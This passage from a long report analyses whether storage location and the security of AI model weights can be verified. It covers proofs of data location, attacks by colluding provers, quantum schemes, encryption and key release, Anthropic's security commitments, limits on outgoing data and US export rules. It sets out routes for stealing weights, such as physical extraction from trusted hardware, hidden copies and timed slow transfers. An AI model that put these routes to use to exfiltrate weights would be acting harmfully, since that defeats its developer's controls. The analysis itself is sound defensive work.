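The circle is wide anyway, because the time limit has to be long enough for honest providers with slow connections. For a provider 300 km from its anchor, *GoAT* allows 9 milliseconds for the network, 5 for starting the exchange, 3.5 for processing and 2 for reading the blocks:

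9 + 5 + 3.5 + 2 = 19.5 ms

A cheat with a direct fibre connection and very fast hardware could use nearly all of that time for travel. At 100 km per millisecond, the blocks could be up to 1,950 km from the anchor. If the anchor were in Frankfurt, the blocks could be in Istanbul or Algiers.

Maram and colleagues tested the system for over a week with ten anchors, five in the United States and five in Britain. They report circles with a radius as small as 500 km, but a circle that size around Frankfurt would still include Paris and Zurich. Larger files also take longer to read. The timed step took about 1 millisecond for files of up to 16 gigabytes and about 4 milliseconds for a 256-gigabyte file, which was the largest they tested and about an eighth the size of the developer's weights.

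GoAT lets the provider choose when to run each test, so a dishonest provider could download the file just beforehand and delete it afterwards. GoAT relies on the cost of moving data to prevent this. At Amazon's 2021 prices, storing a terabyte for half an hour brought in at most 2 cents, while moving a terabyte out of Amazon's cloud cost at least $20. Frequent tests would therefore make cheating unprofitable for a company that earns its money from storage fees, but they would hardly deter someone who profits from the file's contents.

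### Cheats who work together

*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that no exchange of ordinary messages can establish where someone is if cheats in other places cooperate. The result applies when the honest party differs from the cheats only in location, so the cheats can do any calculation the honest party can.

A simple case has two landmarks 600 km apart, and a prover who claims to be halfway between them. Both landmarks send a question at the speed of light. The two questions would reach an honest prover after 1 millisecond, and the prover's answer, which depends on both, would get back to the landmarks after 2. Now suppose that nobody is at the halfway point, but there is a cheat 150 km to either side of it:

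- After 0.5 milliseconds, each cheat intercepts the question from the nearer landmark and forwards it to the other cheat.
- After 1.5 milliseconds, each cheat has both questions, works out the answer and sends it to the nearer landmark.
- After 2 milliseconds, both landmarks receive the correct answer, exactly when they expect it.

The same attack works in three dimensions with more landmarks, using at most one cheat per landmark. Harder questions don't prevent it, because the cheats can run the same program as an honest prover.

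A fast reply to a single landmark still shows that whoever answered was nearby. But circles drawn around several landmarks don't show that the prover is where they overlap, because a different cheater may have answered each landmark.

AI chips can avoid this problem if each prover has tamper-proof hardware that nobody can clone, a solution Chandran and colleagues mention. If only one chip has the signing key, two devices can't answer two landmarks at once. But anyone with a copy of a file can answer questions about it. A provider with copies beside landmarks in Paris, Warsaw and Milan could delay its replies to make it look as if its only copy was in Munich, even though it had none there.

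### Limited storage and quantum signals

Besides trusted hardware, *Private proofs of when and where* (2026) lists two ways around the impossibility result: assuming cheaters have limited storage, and using quantum signals.

Chandran and colleagues developed the storage approach. One landmark broadcasts a huge stream of random data, and another sends a short key that selects which parts of the stream to use. The landmarks time the two signals to meet at the claimed place, where an honest prover can pick out the right parts as they go by. A cheating prover closer to the first landmark sees the stream before the key arrives, so it has to store the whole stream or guess which parts the key will select. In three dimensions, the method needs four landmarks surrounding the claimed place.

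The proof assumes that the cheats can together store only a fixed fraction of the stream. That may be reasonable for a thief with a radio, but it is harder to justify for a cloud provider, whose business is storing data. *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* (Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2017) notes that the security proofs also need a strong restriction on how the cheats may combine the information they receive. It shows that proving security without this restriction would settle a long-standing open problem in communication complexity.

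Quantum schemes rely on the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Adrian Kent first investigated them in 2002, according to *What is position-based cryptography?* from CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science. In the most studied version, one landmark sends the prover a photon, a single particle of light, that carries one bit. The prover can measure the photon in two ways, but only one reliably reveals the bit, and each landmark sends half of the information needed to tell which. A cheat who intercepts the photon can't keep one copy to measure and forward another to his accomplice, so the attack that works on ordinary messages fails.

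Cheats can get around this if they share entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated at any distance. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues proved in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* that cheats with enough entanglement can defeat any such scheme, but that secure schemes exist if the cheats share none. Researchers have since tried to show that cheats would need far more quantum equipment than an honest prover. May and Verduyn Lunel (2026) proved in *Quantum gate lower bounds for loss-tolerant position verification* that the number of quantum operations the cheats need grows almost in proportion to the length of the landmarks' messages, while an honest prover needs only a few.

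Their result holds only if fewer than half of the photons are lost. Otherwise a cheat can guess which way to measure each photon, answer when the guess is right, and claim that the photon was lost when it is wrong. He never gives a wrong answer and reports a loss half the time. Ordinary optical fibre loses half of its light in about 15 km, so this severely limits the distance. *Arbitrarily Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification in a Single Execution* (Escolà-Farràs, Škorić and Speelman, 2026) describes a protocol that tolerates any amount of loss on the way to the prover, provided that the cheats have limited entanglement. In this protocol, the prover first commits to having received a photon. According to May and Verduyn Lunel, nobody had carried out that step in an experiment as of August 2026.

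The experiments so far cover short distances. Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, placed two verifiers 195 metres apart and ran their protocol 335 times over two days, for two or four minutes each. They confined the prover to a region that, measured along a line, was about two and a half times smaller than the best method without quantum signals could achieve. They didn't need to trust the quantum devices, but they had to assume that attackers began each trial with almost no entanglement.

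Even a perfected version would not locate a customer's stored files. Kavuri and colleagues can conclude that a device performed a quantum measurement inside the target region, but the measurement does not involve files on a disk beside that device.

### Why no test rules out another copy

Suppose that somebody solved all these problems, and the developer in California could prove to the nearest metre that its weights were on a particular disk in Frankfurt. It still couldn't prove that they were nowhere else. The argument has three premises:

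1. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged.
2. A test can detect only a copy that takes part in it.
3. Whoever holds an extra copy can keep it out of the test.

If these are true, the disk in Frankfurt will return the same answers at the same speed whether or not there is a duplicate in Virginia. Even a thousand successful tests therefore give the developer no reason to think a duplicate is less likely.

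Copying an ordinary file does not change the file or the answers computed from it when its location is tested. Copying may leave a log entry or a burst of network traffic, and both are worth looking for.

Testing more places doesn't get around the second premise, because a provider can prove that it has a file but has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't. If the developer sends its questions to every data centre in the world and a server in Virginia doesn't answer, the developer can't tell whether the server lacks the file or the provider is hiding a copy there.

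The third premise could fail if a court ordered the provider to disclose every copy, or if inspectors searched its buildings. These methods may work, but the first depends on the provider's honesty and the second on how thorough the search is, and neither would find a disk in a drawer that nobody has told the inspectors about.

*Addressing the Data Location Assurance Problem of Cloud Storage Environments* (Noman, 2018) describes a similar difficulty. Because the provider physically controls the data, a user can hardly detect whether a copy is also in a data centre where it shouldn't be. TikTok could have shown every day that European users' data was in Singapore, and the test would never have revealed the files in China.

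Tests can, however, establish a minimum number of copies. Filecoin, a storage network without a central operator, requires its members to prove that they hold several copies of a file, and GoAT can show that the copies are in different regions. The customers Benson and colleagues considered wanted this assurance, but a developer protecting model weights needs to know the maximum number of copies, which these tests can't establish.

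The cost of storing an extra copy of model weights is trivial for anyone who wants to run the model without paying to train it. At the storage price that GoAT uses, a second copy of the two-terabyte weights would cost less than $60 a month. Abbas and Aslam report that the designers of one location test assumed that storage costs would discourage a provider that has to keep a file in Frankfurt from keeping it in Virginia as well. That may be true of a photo archive that nobody looks at.

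How much extra copies matter depends on the residency law. *GoAT* distinguishes laws that require a copy of the data inside the country from stricter ones that forbid sending it abroad. Its test is enough for laws that only require a local copy, but *GoAT* acknowledges that checking compliance with a ban on transfers would also require trusted hardware.

### Making extra copies useless

The best reply to this argument is that extra copies can be made useless even if nobody can count them. If the weights are encrypted, a thousand copies in Virginia are harmless as long as the key goes only to approved machines in approved places. The developer then has to control one key and the machines that receive it, rather than find every copy.

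Abbas and Aslam built a prototype of this using OpenStack, a set of open-source programs for running clouds. The customer uploads encrypted data and gives the key to an independent attestation server. When a cloud machine starts, it obtains its location, for example from a satellite receiver, and its TPM records the location and the software. If the attestation server approves both, it encrypts the key so that only that TPM can recover it, and only while the records stay the same. If the machine restarts in another country, the recorded location will be different and the TPM will not decrypt the key.

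Abbas and Aslam allow the scheme to get the location from a receiver on the machine's circuit board, one on the data centre's roof, or a central database that the machine consults when it starts. A faked satellite signal or a wrong database entry would defeat the scheme. The customer also has to trust the attestation server not to release or lose the key.

The key is also a file, so the problem of extra copies applies to it too. The TPM can prove that it has the key, but not that nobody else does. The reply therefore works only if the key has never been outside hardware or people that the developer trusts. TEE.fail showed that people with physical access can extract secrets from hardware meant to protect them. Copying a key is also much easier to overlook than copying two terabytes, because a key is small enough to fit in a text message.

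The approved machine also has to decrypt the weights to use them, and in Abbas and Aslam's design it may store the data unencrypted. The developer therefore has to trust the machine's software and operator, or limit how much data can leave.

These assumptions are demanding, but they concern a known list of machines, which the developer can check through attestation, timing tests and inspection. A developer that keeps this list short and never lets readable weights onto an ordinary disk has much better grounds for confidence than one that tests every hour where its files are.

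The encryption also has to last as long as the weights are worth stealing, because someone who can't read an encrypted copy today can keep it in case the key leaks. If the key leaked in three years, the developer could re-encrypt its own copies with a new key, but the old key would still open the copy in Virginia.

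## Security commitments for model weights in outside clouds

A machine must decrypt a model's weights before it can run the model for customers. The machines that run Claude often belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic therefore depends partly on these three companies to keep its promise to protect Claude's weights, and at least one of them, Google, develops competing models.

A developer in that position can truthfully describe its own precautions, such as encrypting the weights and refusing the key to any machine that fails its checks. It can also say what its contracts require of the cloud company. But it can't know that everyone there obeys the contracts, and it can't prove that nobody has taken the weights, because no test can rule out an extra copy.

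### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* gave developers a common scale for such promises. It has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker the developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as employees |
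| SL4 | Leading state-backed hacking groups in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when stealing the weights is a top priority |

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, summarises RAND's recommendations for the top two security levels. RAND strongly recommends running the model in a TEE where one is available, on three conditions. The TEE must withstand physical attacks, and it must generate the key that encrypts the weights and keep that key inside. The developer must also fix, audit and sign the code in advance, so that it uses the weights only to run the model. At SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts who search for unknown flaws in every component, including the TEE.

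Today's server hardware doesn't meet the condition about physical attacks on its own. Intel and AMD exclude physical tampering from their security guarantees, and TEE.fail showed that such tampering can defeat their protections. A developer that claimed SL4 for weights in a rented data centre would have to rely on the cloud company's locks and guards to prevent physical attacks.

According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an unofficial summary of a company announcement, RAND considers protection from state-level attackers (SL5) "currently not possible".

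### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it has revised many times since 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required models with certain dangerous capabilities to meet a security standard called ASL-3, which meant being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

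The policy covered attackers including hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources.

Version 2.2 also weakened the promise about insiders. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from it. From 14 May 2025 it excluded every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The promise still covered insiders without such access, who have the least opportunity to steal the weights.

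Anthropic reasoned that the main danger from these models came from large numbers of people getting past their filters, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to that danger. This is a fair argument about biological weapons, the threat Anthropic had in mind. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know whether a competitor could get the weights.

Later that month Anthropic published a report on how it had implemented the standard to protect against non-state attackers. The measures included limits on outgoing data, controls on which software staff can run, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions.

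Anthropic (2026) rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

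Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out the company's own plan to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only in its recommendations for the industry, which apply to models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons and to models that could automate AI research. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone. However, if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that could automate AI research, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained.

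Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, describes automated research as plausible "as soon as early 2027", months before the 1 July 2027 target date for the company's main programme of security improvements. The goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of the items on a list by that date. In October Anthropic added the security of bare-metal machines and the physical security of data centres to the programme, because it is building more of its own data centres and running more machines without a cloud company's software.

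Anthropic acknowledges some of the difficulties. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had not concentrated on matching physical security. It also warns that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

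Outsiders can check the wording of these commitments, because Anthropic publishes each version of the policy with a list of changes and keeps an archive of old roadmap goals. They can also see when a deadline has passed and how Anthropic grades itself, but they can't check the security controls themselves. Anthropic redacts the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, so the public might learn that Anthropic had met a goal but couldn't test whether the weights were any safer.

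### Whether the promise covers the cloud company's staff

Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Version 3.4 has no such requirement, but it makes a senior employee responsible for checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy. It also has no separate rule for overseas sites, although Bedrock offers Claude Opus 5 in regions from Oregon to Melbourne.

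Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company had already broken version 2.2. His argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams.
2. Claude is available in so many cloud regions that its weights must be in many ordinary data centres.
3. An executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give a team almost unlimited physical access to those machines.
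4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.

The second step is a strong inference from public lists of regions. The fourth is plausible, since researchers with physical access have extracted secrets even from machines designed to protect them. Habryka had no evidence that anyone had tried. He guessed a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

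Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud and had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka reports that Clinton later pointed to the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders.

Another Anthropic employee also replied that the scenario was outside the policy's scope and doubted that any of the three companies had a team for stealing from partners. He counted people outside Anthropic as insiders if they had authorised access to the weights, and did not believe thousands of people at the partners had such access.

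Habryka objected that the policy's definition referred to access to *systems* that process the weights, which data centre executives certainly have. He estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while he and the people he consulted had expected 50 to 100.

Whether Anthropic promised to stop a technician in a Frankfurt data centre depends on what "insider" means. If it means anyone with access to the machines, the technician is a sophisticated insider, whom Anthropic did not promise to stop. If it means someone authorised to handle the weights, the technician is an ordinary attacker, whom Anthropic did promise to stop. Keeping that promise would depend heavily on Amazon's or Google's physical security, because the technician can carry out the physical attacks that the chip makers exclude from their security guarantees.

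Anthropic's reading is plausible, because security specialists often count contractors and partners as insiders. But a commitment that can be read in such different ways is hard to hold anyone to. The employee said he would push for a clearer version. Version 3.4 refers back to the ASL-3 protections but doesn't define "insider" for them.

### Confidential inference

*Confidential Inference Systems* describes how a cloud company could run a developer's model without being able to read its weights, so that the developer depends less on the company. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. The design relies on key release, so the weights stay encrypted in ordinary cloud storage until a machine passes attestation. The cloud company starts a small program, the loader, inside a TEE whose only outside connection is one channel through the host machine. The loader obtains the key,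 decrypts the weights, loads the model and passes requests to it.

The loader contains no secrets of its own, so the developer and the cloud company can both read its source code and check that it uses the weights only to run the model. The same loader can serve many models, so neither company has to repeat the inspection for every release.

Reading the source code isn't enough, however, because the machine runs a compiled version, and whoever compiles the program could add something to it. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same file. The developer and the cloud company each compile the program and compare the results. If the files match, both know which program the hash in the attestation report refers to.

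The location of the key server matters as much as the loader. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options:

- The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but the cloud company could technically use it to decrypt the weights. So could an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account.
- A server that the developer runs elsewhere removes the cloud company from the decision. The developer then has to build and protect the server itself, and check attestation reports correctly.
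- A key server inside the TEE ensures that the key never leaves protected hardware, and RAND's top two levels effectively require it. It is also difficult to build, because some TEEs have nowhere to store a key permanently.

One proposal for especially risky models is to keep the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. This would give an intruder fewer opportunities to request the key, but it wouldn't protect weights that a machine had already decrypted.

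#### What the cloud company has to guarantee

The design replaces general trust in the cloud company with several specific guarantees. The company must provide hardware that isolates the TEE's memory and computation from everything else on the machine. It must also guarantee that the hardware's signing key hasn't leaked and that the hardware measures software correctly.

The company may also promise to restrict its own staff. AWS's terms of service include this promise for Nitro, the system beneath its virtual machines, which AWS designed to give operators no access to customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders can hardly verify such a restriction, but NCC Group, which TikTok later hired as its monitor, examined AWS's claims and published its findings in 2023. That is better evidence than exists for most promises about weights, though it describes the system as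 it was three years ago.

#### What the design leaves out

The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic excludes the security of connections between chips from its scope, although for a large model those connections carry data that the developer wants to protect.

The design also protects the weights only while the model is answering requests. A careless backup could expose them. So could the unencrypted copy that normally exists when training ends, unless the developer destroys it or also trains the model inside a TEE. The paper, published four months before TEE.fail, lists physical attacks among the risks.

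Anthropic helped write the paper, but the paper sets out design principles and doesn't claim that Claude runs this way. Habryka took the paper's publication as a hint that the clouds didn't yet meet all its recommendations. A developer that adopted the design could check the attestation reports itself. If it also published the loader's source code and let customers request reports, they could check which program was handling their data. Neither check would show an outsider whether the developer had kept an unprotected copy of the weights somewhere else.

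### Models on a customer's own hardware

Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, want to run a proprietary model on their own servers. The customer then controls both the building and the machines, and may be the party the developer most needs protection from.

Nvidia promotes confidential computing for this purpose. Its *Confidential Computing for AI* promises that "even infrastructure administrators with full system privileges" cannot access the data or models inside the TEE, and describes trust as "mathematically enforced".

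Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* is more careful and divides responsibility among the parties. The developer defines which software may receive the key. The customer decides which data goes in and how long to keep the outputs and logs. The operator has to keep the machines running but should never see the weights. A key-release authority checks the attestation reports and hands over the keys.

This arrangement should stop an administrator from reading the machine's memory with ordinary tools, or copying unencrypted weights from a disk. But Nvidia lists several things that it doesn't protect against:

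- physical attacks;
- side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing;
- flaws in the program that runs the model;
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service.

The exclusion of physical attacks is more serious on a customer's premises than in a large cloud. A developer that rents from Google can argue that Google has guards and would risk its reputation if one of its technicians opened a server. A customer that houses the server can open it whenever it likes, and the equipment for a physical attack can be cheap. Most hospitals have no reason to steal a model, but a developer that sent its best model to hundreds of customers would be relying on every one of them to be honest and to keep intruders out of the server room.

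The security commitment doesn't cover a compromised key-release administrator, so somebody always has to be trustworthy. The claim that "administrators can't reach the model" is true, at best, of the people who run the machines, not of those who decide which machines get the key. The developer can control key release itself, which is safest for the weights, but it then needs to protect its own staff and systems against bribery, coercion and intrusion.

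Nvidia publishes this threat model, so a developer's customers or insurers can compare a promise of "confidential" hosting with the threats Nvidia excludes. They would still have to ask the developer who controls the release of the keys and what stops people at each site from opening the servers.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights have one property that helps the defender, which is their size. A developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. If the file has size S and data can leave at a rate r, copying it out takes

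t = S / r

For two terabytes of weights and a connection of 1 gigabit per second, or 125 million bytes per second:

2,000,000,000,000 / 125,000,000 = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

At 1 megabyte per second, the same copy takes 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days.

Such a low limit needn't affect customers, because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. A 500-word reply is about three kilobytes, so a connection limited to 1 megabyte per second could still carry more than 300 such replies per second. Images and video would need more bandwidth.

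The limit gives the developer time to notice a theft, but doesn't prevent it. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring has a 20% chance of detecting the transfer on any given day. It would then have more than a 99% chance of catching a 23-day transfer, but only about a 4% chance of catching a 4.4-hour one. Without monitoring, the slower transfer only delays the thief by about three weeks.

The developer has to count all the data that can leave, across every machine. If each of 100 servers may send 1 megabyte per second, the total is 100 megabytes per second, and two terabytes could leave in less than six hours. The time also depends on the size of the file. A version of the same model at four bits per parameter is only half a terabyte, which cuts the time at 1 megabyte per second from 23 days to about six.

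Weights can also leave without crossing the network. For example, a person with access to the building can carry two terabytes out on a disk. The bandwidth limit also doesn't protect the decryption key. At 1 megabyte per second, a 32-byte key takes about 32 millionths of a second to send, and anyone who already had the encrypted weights would need only that key to decrypt them.

The developer also has to deliver each new model to every region that will serve it. At 1 megabyte per second, one delivery would take 23 days, so new weights need a faster route. The limit doesn't protect any data that can be sent over that route. Sending only encrypted files over it and requiring two people to approve each transfer would reduce the risk.

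A traffic limit also doesn't stop distillation, in which somebody trains another model on the first model's answers, because the limit has to let those answers through. Anthropic dropped protection against distillation from its lower security standard, ASL-2, in October 2024 because it judged that the models under that standard weren't yet dangerous enough to require it.

A related project checks the content of outgoing data rather than its volume. Anthropic has built a prototype, running on its live service, that checks whether the model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. It has also begun signing all internal traffic that carries model outputs, and has found one rare, harmless fault through the signatures. These checks should make it harder to pass off other data as ordinary answers, but they are meant to protect the integrity of the answers and can't show where the weights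 are.

In an outside cloud, it also matters who enforces the rate limit. If the cloud company's network equipment enforces it, the limit stops an intruder but not the cloud company. If the loader inside the TEE enforces it, the host's software can't switch it off, but someone who extracted the weights from the hardware would bypass it. The public can do the arithmetic but can't measure the rate a developer has set or find out whether it applies in every partner's data centre.

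### Who reviews the promises

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, from February 2026, had an appendix of about two pages on the security of model weights. The second, from August, is 186 pages long and has a revised appendix, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary.

The August report shows both the value and the limits of self-reporting. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological and chemical misuse had a gap that it did not notice for eleven months, and it revised its earlier assessment of that risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a second incident, in which a few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to Anthropic's service and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the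 company's most capable. The route was open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it the day it learned of it.

Anthropic says nobody took any weights. That is quite likely, since this kind of key lets someone query the model but not download it. But Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip, and a company whose monitoring missed unauthorised use for weeks might also miss a slow transfer of data.

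Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review, but neither is an inspection of weight security. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to examine whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time without examining whether anyone could steal the weights.

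The other review is of the Risk Reports. It is compulsory only if a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. The reviewers see almost the whole report, can publish their disagreements, and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But they are expected to have expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities, not in data centre security, and they review only the report, with no right under the policy to enter Amazon's buildings.

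Anthropic has argued for legal duties that would go further. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls weights valuable targets for well-resourced states and proposes that developers engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review. A framework Anthropic (2026) released in June counts the unauthorised removal of weights as a "critical safety incident". A duty to report such incidents would make concealment riskier, but it would not help with thefts the developer never discovered.

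### The auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

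The published commitments don't mention model weights. An auditor might examine weight security under "technical safety controls", or might look only at how the models behave. As of early December, there was no public commitment that any auditor would examine weight security, and no public deadline for finishing the audits. Much will depend on the contracts between the companies and the auditors they choose, as with the SOC 2 reports that cloud providers commission.

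Another obstacle for an auditor examining Claude's weights in outside clouds is that Amazon and Microsoft, which both host Claude, did not sign the accord. Anthropic can open its own offices and records to an auditor, but it can't let one into an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt unless Amazon agrees. The auditor could read Anthropic's contract with Amazon, inspect the key server's logs, check which machines had received the key, and ask for evidence from Amazon's own auditors. These checks would be considerably better than relying on a public statement, but the auditor would still have to take the word of Amazon and its auditors on the physical security of the machines.

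Outsiders know even less about what happens when the government holds a model. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) says a federal framework for reviewing new models reportedly requires high-security environments, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access during a 30-day review. These protections are sensible, and some are stricter than anything in Anthropic's public plan. But the administration has declined to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), so outsiders can't compare the protections with RAND's levels or find out who checks the logs.

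## Export rules on the location and use of compute

Anthropic's promises about its weights are voluntary, but export rules are legally binding. A company that breaks the US rules can lose its supply of chips, and its staff can go to prison. Until recently, the US rules on AI chips mostly covered where a chip went and who bought it. Since 19 November 2026, they have also covered who uses it remotely.

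Rules on the export of AI chips and models depend on different facts, and evidence for one of these facts may be useless for another:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What somebody has to verify |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on data centres with Chinese customers (§ 744.24) | In force | Who ultimately owns the customer, and how much computing power it gets |
| US licences for five more countries | In force | Where the chip is, and where its buyer has its headquarters |
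| US control on model weights (4E091) | Removed, never enforced | Where the weights are, and who receives them |
| Chinese controls on AI technologies | Proposed | Where the model runs |
| US Chip Security Act | Bill in Congress | Where the chip is |

### Renting chips before November 2026

US export law long treated renting a computer differently from buying one. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that export rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. A company in Shenzhen could therefore use chips in a Malaysian data centre even if shipping those chips to Shenzhen would have required a licence.

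The rules on buying chips were stricter than those on renting them. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is in another country. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur therefore couldn't buy advanced chips unless the seller had a licence, but it could rent thousands of them from another company in the same city.

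Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

### The new data centre rule

The November rule is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department used its powers under a 2018 law to skip the usual consultation. BIS, which has to enforce the rule and answer companies' questions about it, disclosed in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had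 "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

The main addition, § 744.24, is an end-use control, meaning that it applies based on what an item will be used for, or for whom, rather than where it goes. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

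The rule can cover a data centre in Johor, Dublin or São Paulo, because the embargo list matters only for the location of the customer's headquarters. Some press reports wrongly described the rule as covering data centres in embargoed countries. US export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by deliberately not asking.

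#### The threshold in chips

Computing power becomes significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

This agrees with Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The threshold is therefore

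12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. Newer chips reach it sooner. The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough.

A customer with 760 H100s would struggle to train a leading model from scratch. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, a threshold US officials have used to identify the most advanced models. But the same chips could run models for many people. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up half a terabyte, which fits in the memory of eight H100s, so the customer could run 95 copies at once.

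The rule thus restricts large-scale training more than serving a finished model. Chinese companies may adapt by training at home and running their models abroad, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of analysis by the research firm of that name.

#### Linked data centres

An operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading one customer's chips over several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the computing power of data centres networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Unconnected sites are of little use for training one model together, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but they are adequate for running separate copies of a finished model.

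To apply this test, BIS needs to know how the sites are connected. The obvious evidence is the network diagrams and configuration files, which the operator writes itself. An auditor on site could check the cables but might miss a link that runs through an outside telecoms company.

BIS calls the customer "an entity" in one passage and "companies" elsewhere. An operator with two unrelated Chinese customers, each using 400 H100s, would therefore want a lawyer to check whether it has to count their chips together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how use is added up as key issues for public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

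#### Data centres that already have such customers

The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and later starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if they had no part in the original export. The rule still applies when a US chip is built into a foreign product, such as a server assembled in Taiwan, although US rules often exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of American parts.

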